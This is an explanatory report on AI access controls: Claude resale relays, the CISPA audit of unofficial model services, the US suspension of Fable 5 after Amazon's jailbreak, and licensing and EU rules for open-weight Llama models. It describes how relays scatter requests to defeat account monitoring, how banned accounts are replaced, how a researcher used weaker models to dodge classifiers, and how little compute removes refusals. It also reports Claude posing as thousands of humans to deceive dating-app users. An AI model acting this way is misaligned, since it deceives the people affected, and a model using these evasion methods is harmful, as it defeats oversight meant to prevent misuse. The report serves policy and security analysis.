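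Claude may also help with a harmful project because each request looks harmless. A Chinese app studio with resold access used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, they talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing chatbot, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. A direct customer could have written the same instructions, so the relay did not cause this failure, but it gave the studio a steady supply of accounts and a way around the regional rules.

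Resale weakens Anthropic's monitoring more than it weakens Claude's refusals. Anthropic normally sees the reseller's account and internet address instead of the customer's. Suppose a reseller has 200 customers and 20 accounts, and sends each request through an account picked at random. If a customer makes ten requests, they will be spread across about eight accounts on average, mixed in with other customers' requests. Software that looks for patterns within an account would detect only part of this customer's activity, and might treat different customers' requests as connected. A system that compares requests across accounts would still have to work out which ones came from the same person.

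If Anthropic bans one of the 20 accounts, all 200 customers can continue through the other 19 while the reseller finds a replacement. TechInformed reported on a real network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and Anthropic said a new account immediately replaced each one it banned. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform, the operator regained access within days. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

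A reseller can put many people on one account. Anthropic found one such account, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. The classifiers allowed it because the work had legitimate medical uses and aimed to weaken the virus. A reviewer would want to know who was asking, but the account details described the reseller, not the customer.

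Investigators can sometimes still identify the user. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from information attached to their requests, according to TechInformed. A grant application may also name the laboratory that will do the work. But this takes an investigation, and users who have been identified can still switch to another relay.

The usage policy has even less force. The person who accepted Anthropic's terms to open the account may have been an account dealer using a false name. The policy also covers the reseller's customers, but Anthropic cannot warn or sue people it cannot identify. Honest customers also cannot easily appeal when the reseller's account disappears. A reseller could screen its customers, as legitimate businesses built on Claude can, but it would lose sales and gain no protection from a ban.

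The reseller can also keep every prompt and answer. This makes it best placed to spot a customer's misuse, but it has no duty to look for it. A programmer's records may include a company's source code as well as personal details. Chinese developers say that some resellers sell the logs for training other models, and warn of fraud and blackmail. Qian could not verify how widespread such sales are, but notes that collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

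### The CISPA audit

A buyer also has to trust that the reseller is supplying Claude at all. The best evidence on this is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, although it tested other models. It searched the published code of academic papers for unofficial services and identified 17, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals who did not properly disclose their identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time of writing.

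The team tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for 24 combinations of service and model. They sent the same questions to these services and to the developers' official APIs, and averaged the results of three runs.

In the best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the three unofficial services. On a legal reasoning test, it scored at least 40 points lower through the unofficial services. Someone relying on the resold version for medical advice would have been using a much less accurate model than they thought.

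Qian cites the medical result as evidence of model swapping, but Gemini, the model involved, passed the identity test on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have supplied the real Gemini but saved money by reducing or turning off its step-by-step reasoning, which buyers had not chosen.

For the identity test, the researchers sent a fixed set of questions and compared the style and content of the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. On one service, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. On two, the model sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled DeepSeek's cheaper model without extended reasoning. In some mismatches, however, buyers of an older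 Gemini apparently received a newer one.

The researchers checked the test on services they had built themselves, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 failures. The test's matches to specific models are less certain. Two services' versions of GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, where a model that small should have done far worse. The test may have picked the wrong match, or the services may have switched models between tests.

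The services also varied in quality, and higher prices did not predict better results. On science and mathematics questions, one scored less than 3 points below the official APIs on average, and another almost 10 points below.

The safety tests used harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreak techniques. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. With one technique, the resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than the official version, scoring about 0.67 compared with 0.90. With another, GPT-5 mini scored very low both through one unofficial service (0.04) and through OpenAI (0.02).

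These results show that safety tests on the official API do not predict how a resold version will behave, but not that resold models are generally more dangerous. A lower score need not mean better safeguards, because a model that reasons less may fail to understand a disguised request or give a useless answer. The tests behind these results also left out plain harmful requests, which are probably a better guide to what an ordinary user would encounter.

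### Another developer's safeguards

A customer might ask a transfer station for Claude Opus and receive Qwen. Any refusals would then come from Alibaba's training. The request would never reach Anthropic's classifiers, and its investigators would have no record of it. The customer might still think Anthropic had approved the answer, or blame Anthropic if it was dangerous.

| What the reseller supplies | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Who receives the prompt |
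|---|---|---|---|
| The Claude model the customer chose | That model's | Anthropic's for that model | The reseller, and Anthropic or its cloud partner |
| A cheaper Claude model | The cheaper model's | Anthropic's, which may be lighter | The reseller, and Anthropic or its cloud partner |
| Another company's model through its API | The other company's | The other company's, if it uses any | The reseller and the other company |
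| An open-weight model on the reseller's computers | Those left in that copy | Only any that the reseller installs | The reseller |

A reseller that swaps in a cheaper Claude model to save money could give its customers weaker safeguards as well as a less capable model. Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported country using two of its weakest models for bird flu research because the classifiers on its stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given only limited help.

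Customers cannot easily check whether the model they bought is Claude. Asking the model proves little, since a reseller can instruct it to say it is Claude. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software test that works on every service and reliably catches a reseller determined to cheat. A reseller that swaps the model for only some requests is especially hard to detect. Hardware that can prove which model it is running offers stronger evidence, but a dishonest reseller has no reason to install it.

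Newer tests may make cheating harder. *KBF* (2026) proposes ordinary-looking questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to give different answers. An auditor collects the real model's answers from the official API and compares them with the reseller's. Chinese buyers have no official access to Claude, so they would need someone in a supported country to collect the real model's answers. Websites that test resellers have started to appear, and some resellers display badges claiming that their models have passed. A pass applies only to the requests in the test, because the reseller can change the model the next day.

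### Do the limits create the market?

Qian argues that Anthropic's geographic limits push determined users into a market the company cannot monitor. Each new barrier makes access more expensive, so anyone who can provide it more cheaply can profit. The resulting relays are open to people other than Chinese programmers, so a terrorist could use one to hide from a developer's investigators. The trade in accounts also harms people whose identities criminals collect and reuse. If Anthropic sold Claude directly in China, it would know many customers' names and could investigate their accounts and ban them individually.

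Direct sales would probably shrink the resale market without ending it. A student who could legally pay full price might still prefer to pay a reseller a tenth of that. The services in the CISPA audit also sold DeepSeek's models, which people in China can buy from DeepSeek itself, so regional limits cannot explain the whole trade. Customers who wanted to hide their identity would have little reason to switch to an account in their own name.

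Anthropic's main argument for the limits is that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. Monitoring would not solve this problem, because a Chinese company could use Claude for ordinary programming and later hand the software to the military, and its requests might not reveal this. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company wanted to curb military and intelligence uses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

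Anthropic also wants to stop distillation, in which rivals train their models on Claude's answers and may copy its abilities without its safeguards. In February 2026, it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Fortune (2026) reported that they had reached Claude through relay services. The accusation helps explain why Anthropic wants to keep these companies out, but it also shows that the regional rules had failed to do so. Anthropic's concern goes beyond safety, as its 2025 announcement also mentions the danger of Chinese companies using distillation to compete with American and allied ones.

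The limits do make Claude less convenient to use in China. Users lose accounts without warning, and in November some described identity checks interrupting their programming work. A large company has good reason not to rely on a relay that can read its code and might disappear at any time. Anthropic could therefore reduce heavy corporate use while failing to stop individuals, although the reports about Ant Group and ByteDance suggest that it has not fully curbed corporate use either. No public figures show how much Chinese companies would use Claude if it were freely available. Anthropic alone does not decide whether Claude is available there, since the US government can restrict foreign access to its models.

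The limits are easier to justify for companies that could pass the technology to the Chinese state than for students or academics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers offer academic discounts and sponsored access where export rules permit. Researchers in supported countries could also run the queries for joint projects with Chinese colleagues. The developer would then know who was responsible for the requests, and the researchers would know which model had answered. These measures would do little for the programmers and companies that make up much of the demand.

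The CISPA team also wants developers to provide a simple way to check that a service is running the model it advertises. This would protect buyers from unknowingly receiving another company's model and safeguards. But it would also let resellers who do supply Claude prove it, making it easier for them to sell access that Anthropic forbids.

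## The US order that suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5

The US government can overrule Anthropic's decisions about which countries may use Claude. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier.

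### From release to shutdown

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the US government before release and had explicit approval to deploy it, according to a company source in Axios' *AI+* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models.

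The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern Time the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic's source said officials cited a national security threat but would not explain it. A US official gave a different account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), saying that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had to resolve the issue fast and that export controls were coming. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei rang back after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

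### Whom the order covered

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The order therefore covered a hospital in Manchester, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

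Americans in the United States could legally have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so the company withdrew both models from all users. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without issuing a general rule. It relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used that power before. Others doubted that the power applied, because export rules do not control remote access and Claude's users never receive the model itself. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think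 tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but he gave no specific evidence. Anthropic understood the real trigger to be Amazon's jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

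Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A US official said the government had run its own tests but did not describe the results.

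If Anthropic's tests were right, the shutdown did little to limit foreign customers' ability to find these flaws, since they could still find them with Opus 4.8. The government had a stronger case if it feared that someone would find a broader jailbreak, because only Fable's safeguards stop the public from using the hacking skills it shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic said nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those skills, but thought somebody probably would eventually.

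### What changed before the models returned

According to the US official, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reports that the government's AI testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

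At a 99% block rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They would probably also leave many blocked requests for Anthropic's monitoring to find, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

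Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for releasing models, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

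Anthropic has also offered the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. What Anthropic learns from monitoring foreign customers may therefore reach the US government. The detailed terms are not public, so these customers cannot tell how much Anthropic will share about them.

Access did not return to everyone at the same time:

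| Model and customers | Return of access |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, selected US organisations | After government approval on 26 June |
| Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps and API | 1 July, worldwide |
| Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | To follow "as quickly as possible" |
| Mythos 5, other partners in the United States and abroad | Subject to further talks with the government |

The June approval also covered the selected organisations' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A German engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 before a security team in Germany could. On 3 July, Axios reported that it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

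Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 everywhere, so customers waiting for access through Amazon could not keep using it with the old safeguards.

### One switch for safety and politics

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it after selling access. The customer's software sends a request each time it needs an answer, so the developer can add a classifier, replace the weights or stop answering. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K2.7, but it cannot recall copies of the old one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether open-weight models with the same ability remained unrestricted.

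Revoking access could stop Fable 5 from writing more exploit code, but Anthropic could not recover anything users had saved during the first three days. Anthropic could also have corrected the model without withdrawing it, by training the classifier while Fable 5 was running and perhaps blocking all cybersecurity requests until the classifier was ready. A full shutdown makes more sense when a flaw is dangerous and cannot be contained quickly.

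The same switch can also be used for political reasons, and there were grounds to suspect that here. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. President Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" (Birchall, *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, 2026). When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). In September, he said the administration trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

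This does not prove that the order was a punishment, because the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors and security officials had other complaints. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to get an earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

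Safety and politics may both have influenced the order, but customers abroad would have lost access whatever the reason. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would make it harder to block models for political reasons, while still letting governments correct a dangerous one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice.

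### Dependence on a foreign provider

The order revealed a risk to foreign customers that a contract with Anthropic could not remove. A British company could follow every rule in the usage policy and still lose access to the model because of a dispute in Washington. Storing its data in Britain or holding its own encryption keys would not have helped, because neither would have given it control of the model.

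Politicians in several countries drew this lesson. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The immediate damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could still use older Claude models. A longer suspension covering every Claude model would have done much more damage.

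The European Commission began assessing the order's effects, and its spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. On 17 June, French and German ministers called on Europe to build its own technology quickly, according to Davies (2026). But the EU's main legislative response was already under way, as the Commission had published its plans for more European chips, data centres and AI on 3 June, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

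Some European companies also want models that nobody abroad can switch off. The French telecoms company Orange told Reuters that the episode had made this need "patently clear", according to Marchandon in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Orange said it could run any open model, including Chinese ones, on its own infrastructure. It compared this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because a model run on the buyer's premises does not send data abroad.

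There is little evidence that the suspension moved anyone to self-hosted models. Executives at Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision said they already used models from several providers. Siemens's mix included China's DeepSeek and Qwen, but Renault was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way. None of the executives described moving a particular project from Claude to their company's own servers because of the order. Rising bills from AI agents also gave companies a financial reason to look for alternatives.

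A survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, cited by Birchall, found that geopolitical instability was pushing 46% of British organisations to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. The survey did not compare behaviour before and after the suspension. Keeping work in the home market can also mean using an American company's local data centre. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes an expert who says most European businesses still choose AI mainly on performance and value for money.

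The quickest replacements were other American services. The research firm Gartner suggested that affected customers consider older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 models or Google's Gemini. Any of these would have kept a company's software running in June, but the US government could try to restrict them in the same way. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

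## Llama's licence, Chinese military researchers and the EU's rules on modified models

The US government could cut off foreign users of Fable 5 because Anthropic runs the model. Nobody can do this with Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, because users run their own copies. Meta still sets rules on how people may use the models.

### How a file comes with rules

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lets people use, change and share the model if they follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Under that policy, anyone who uses the model agrees to its rules, which forbid exploiting children and promoting violence or terrorism, among other things. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, so in principle the rules reach each new user.

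The policy also restricts some lawful uses. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a company that manages Burlington's electric grid. The company may not use Llama to run the grid, even if it holds government certificates, but may use it for unrelated work. Meta confirms on the same page that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or the model's answers, so it relies on the company to obey.

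Many developers put no restrictions on how their models are used. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use a model for any purpose if they keep the licence and copyright notices. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen, France's Mistral and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent model families without use restrictions. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 61.5% of models had open-source licences, and 12.1% had "responsible AI" licences that restrict harmful uses.

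| | Llama's licence and policy | MIT or Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Forbidden unless Meta makes an exception | Allowed |
| Removing safety measures | Forbidden in Llama 3.2's terms | Allowed |
| Sharing a copy | Must include the licence and credit Llama | Must include the licence and existing notices |
| Use by companies based in the EU | No rights to recent multimodal models, which handle images as well as text | Allowed |

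A permissive licence means that the developer adds no limits on use beyond those in the law, and illegal uses are still illegal.

### What Chinese military researchers built

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built from Llama for military use. It was meant to gather and process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. Reuters reported on the paper that November in an article carried by The Japan Times (2024).

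The researchers started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which is small by current standards. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Their paper did not specify exactly how the army would use the chatbot, and the reporting does not show that the army ever used it.

Reports differ on whether the base model was Llama 2 or the original Llama. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to the military, warfare and espionage, so building an army intelligence tool on Llama 2 would violate the policy. The researchers may not have needed to change the model's trained refusals, because summarising intelligence reports is a routine task for a model.

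Meta responded that military use of Llama violated its terms. It also told Reuters that the role of a single, outdated American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. The model was indeed outdated, and Chinese developers now publish far more capable ones under permissive licences, which a Chinese military laboratory can build on without breaking any usage policy.

Meta could do little about ChatBIT beyond declaring that the researchers had lost their right to use Llama. Any lawsuit would have been against a foreign army's research institutes, probably in Chinese courts. The public evidence came from the researchers' own paper, and a laboratory that published nothing could have done the same work unnoticed.

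A commentary by RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, urged governments to pay closer attention to military uses of open models. According to Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China out, partly because leading Chinese and American scientists collaborate so much.

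### Exceptions for friendly armies

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta also extended access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The report on ChatBIT probably did not prompt the change, because an arrangement with so many agencies and companies would probably have taken longer than three days to prepare.

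Meta later extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union, according to OraCore's *5 things to know about Meta’s Llama 3 rollout*. It made these exceptions but kept the military ban in its public policy. Government agencies and their partners can still write to Meta about a prohibited use, and the company considers requests case by case.

The ban therefore no longer separates military uses from civilian ones. A tool that processes intelligence for operational decisions could be acceptable if an approved American agency builds it but violate the policy if the Chinese army does. Meta can defend this by saying that it trusts democratic allies to use such a tool lawfully. But outsiders who discover an army using Llama cannot tell from the public policy whether that army has permission, or what conditions Meta set.

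Meta went further on 10 August 2026, when it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, part of a new family of models called Muse, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old" (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). Llama's terms still apply to Llama, but researchers who repeated the ChatBIT project with Glimmer would not need Meta's permission.

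Meta gave up little practical control by doing this, since it could not enforce Llama's ban against the Chinese army anyway, but it gave up its influence over companies that would have respected a ban. How much that matters depends on how many people read and follow a model's licence.

### Terms that disappear on the way to an app

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tried to measure what happens to licence terms as people build on one another's work. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face up to April 2025. They then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched for their names in programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

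A model's name in a program's code does not prove that the program uses the model, because the name may appear only in a comment. The researchers therefore analysed the structure of the code and looked for about 11,000 patterns that indicate a program is running a model. They found 136,375 GitHub projects using 6,999 models. They used software to identify each project's licences and a set of compatibility rules to check whether these conflicted with the model's licence.

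Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) had a licence conflict. In about 97% of these conflicts, a model with some restriction had gone into an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links that began with a licence in the category that includes use-restricting AI licences led to an application with a licence of the same kind, the lowest share of any category.

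Suppose a programmer builds a tutoring app on Llama and publishes it under the MIT licence. A school that downloads the app sees a notice allowing any use and may never learn that Meta forbids some uses. The programmer probably meant no harm, since Jewitt and colleagues suggest that many developers treat a model like ordinary free software. Their tool could recommend a compatible licence in 86.4% of the licence conflicts.

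The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that AI licences generally require an application to pass on the model's terms. When they used a European Commission compatibility table that lacks rules for AI licences, the conflict rate was 3.2%. Many programs also fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, rather than containing it, and the user may see the original licence there. The study is good evidence that notices go missing, but the researchers did not examine whether anyone then used a model for a forbidden purpose.

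Terms also disappear when people modify a model and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of about two million models on Hugging Face, traced families of models and found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to descendant. The Llama and Google Gemma licences were among the most common on parent models. The study suggests that the pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of being sued.

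Websites that host models can enforce some terms that a developer cannot. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Its staff explained one removal by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. It is unclear who asked for the removal, so the case also shows that a website can use a licence to justify taking down political material.

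### Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson, of Princeton, and Lemley, of Stanford, make the most detailed case against relying on these terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Their analysis concerns American law.

A software licence normally gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, so a developer can allow copying on certain conditions and sue people who copy without meeting them. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't give a licence for model weights the same force. US copyright protects human expression, and although engineers choose the training data and method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights work much like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

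Meta could reply that courts protect finished computer programs even though people can't read their ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote such a program in a human-readable language before a machine translated it, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. The software that runs the weights is more likely to have copyright protection, but other programmers can usually write a replacement.

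Without copyright, Meta would have to rely mainly on contract law. A contract might be enforceable against a company that clicked "agree" before downloading Llama, but it would not bind someone who got the file from another person and never agreed to anything. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that restrict copying material that copyright does not protect, though courts in different parts of the country disagree.

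Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help. In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled that people do not break the main federal hacking statute merely by misusing something they have permission to access. Someone who downloads Llama already has the whole model, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that removing its refusals would count as hacking.

The article identified no developer that, by the time of writing, had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Meta had asked websites to take down unofficial copies of the original Llama, but gave up as copies spread and people contested the requests. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had made sexual images of real people in breach of its terms. San Francisco's city attorney sued over websites that misused open models in this way, but the models' developers did not.

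This evidence does not prove that a developer would lose, because a company may avoid suing due to the cost or bad publicity. Henderson and Lemley also accept that a narrow, specific term could be enforced against someone who had agreed to it. Until a court decides such a case, neither Meta nor its users can be sure who would win.

The terms can still influence people who want to follow them. A bank's lawyers would probably tell it to obey Llama's policy rather than spend years challenging it in court, and the Burlington electric company would probably choose another model for its grid. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this effect on corporate users and cite research finding that people feel they should honour contracts that the law would not enforce.

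Clearer terms might strengthen this effect. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff and colleagues (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but their wording varied. The researchers favour standard clauses that developers can adapt with the help of software. A company using five models could then check its plans against one familiar set of rules. The licence-drift study suggests that many programmers would still ignore the rules, but it covered public GitHub projects, which are a poor guide to what banks and hospitals do.

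Licence terms can also deter legitimate research by people who obey the law. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users to intentionally remove its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. A university that wants to test how easily the model's refusals can be removed may abandon the project on legal advice, even though the terms would not stop a criminal from removing them.

### When a modifier becomes the provider in Europe

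Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. The European Union's AI Act forbids some uses, and also places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market, wherever that company is based. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have covered ChatBIT.

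Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*. Systemic risk means the large-scale danger associated with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

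The Commission uses computing power to judge whether a change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the modifier becomes the provider if the change takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that number and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

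Suppose a company takes a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations and spends 10²⁰ operations on fine-tuning that removes its refusals. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, or 10²⁵ operations. The company has used one 100,000th of that, so under the rule of thumb it does not become the provider.

| Original model | Line for the modifier | How far 10²⁰ operations fall short |
|---|---|---|
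| Trained with 3×10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | By a factor of 100,000 |
| Systemic risk, training compute unknown | About 3.3×10²⁴ | By a factor of about 33,000 |
| Other general-purpose model, training compute unknown | About 3.3×10²² | By a factor of about 330 |

Removing refusals can take far less than 10²⁰ operations. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At that size, 10²⁰ operations would be enough to train on about 400 million tokens. In the experiment described at the start, 300 harmful examples were enough to make much smaller models comply. If each example were 1,000 tokens long, one pass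 through them on Muse Spark Open would take about 8×10¹⁶ operations, although a larger model might need more examples.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because larger models need more computing power for the same amount of additional training. It also wanted to avoid imposing paperwork on every firm that trains a model to use legal vocabulary or write better Estonian. Although computing power is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, it is a poor guide to whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

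The guidelines leave some room for a different result, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a model has changed in this way if it used to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and now answers them. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and specifies the one-third threshold. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a strong reply if the Commission tried to fine it. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

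For most models, a modifier that crossed the threshold would only have to document its changes, summarise the data it had added and have a policy for complying with copyright. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified version would too, and the modifier would also have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

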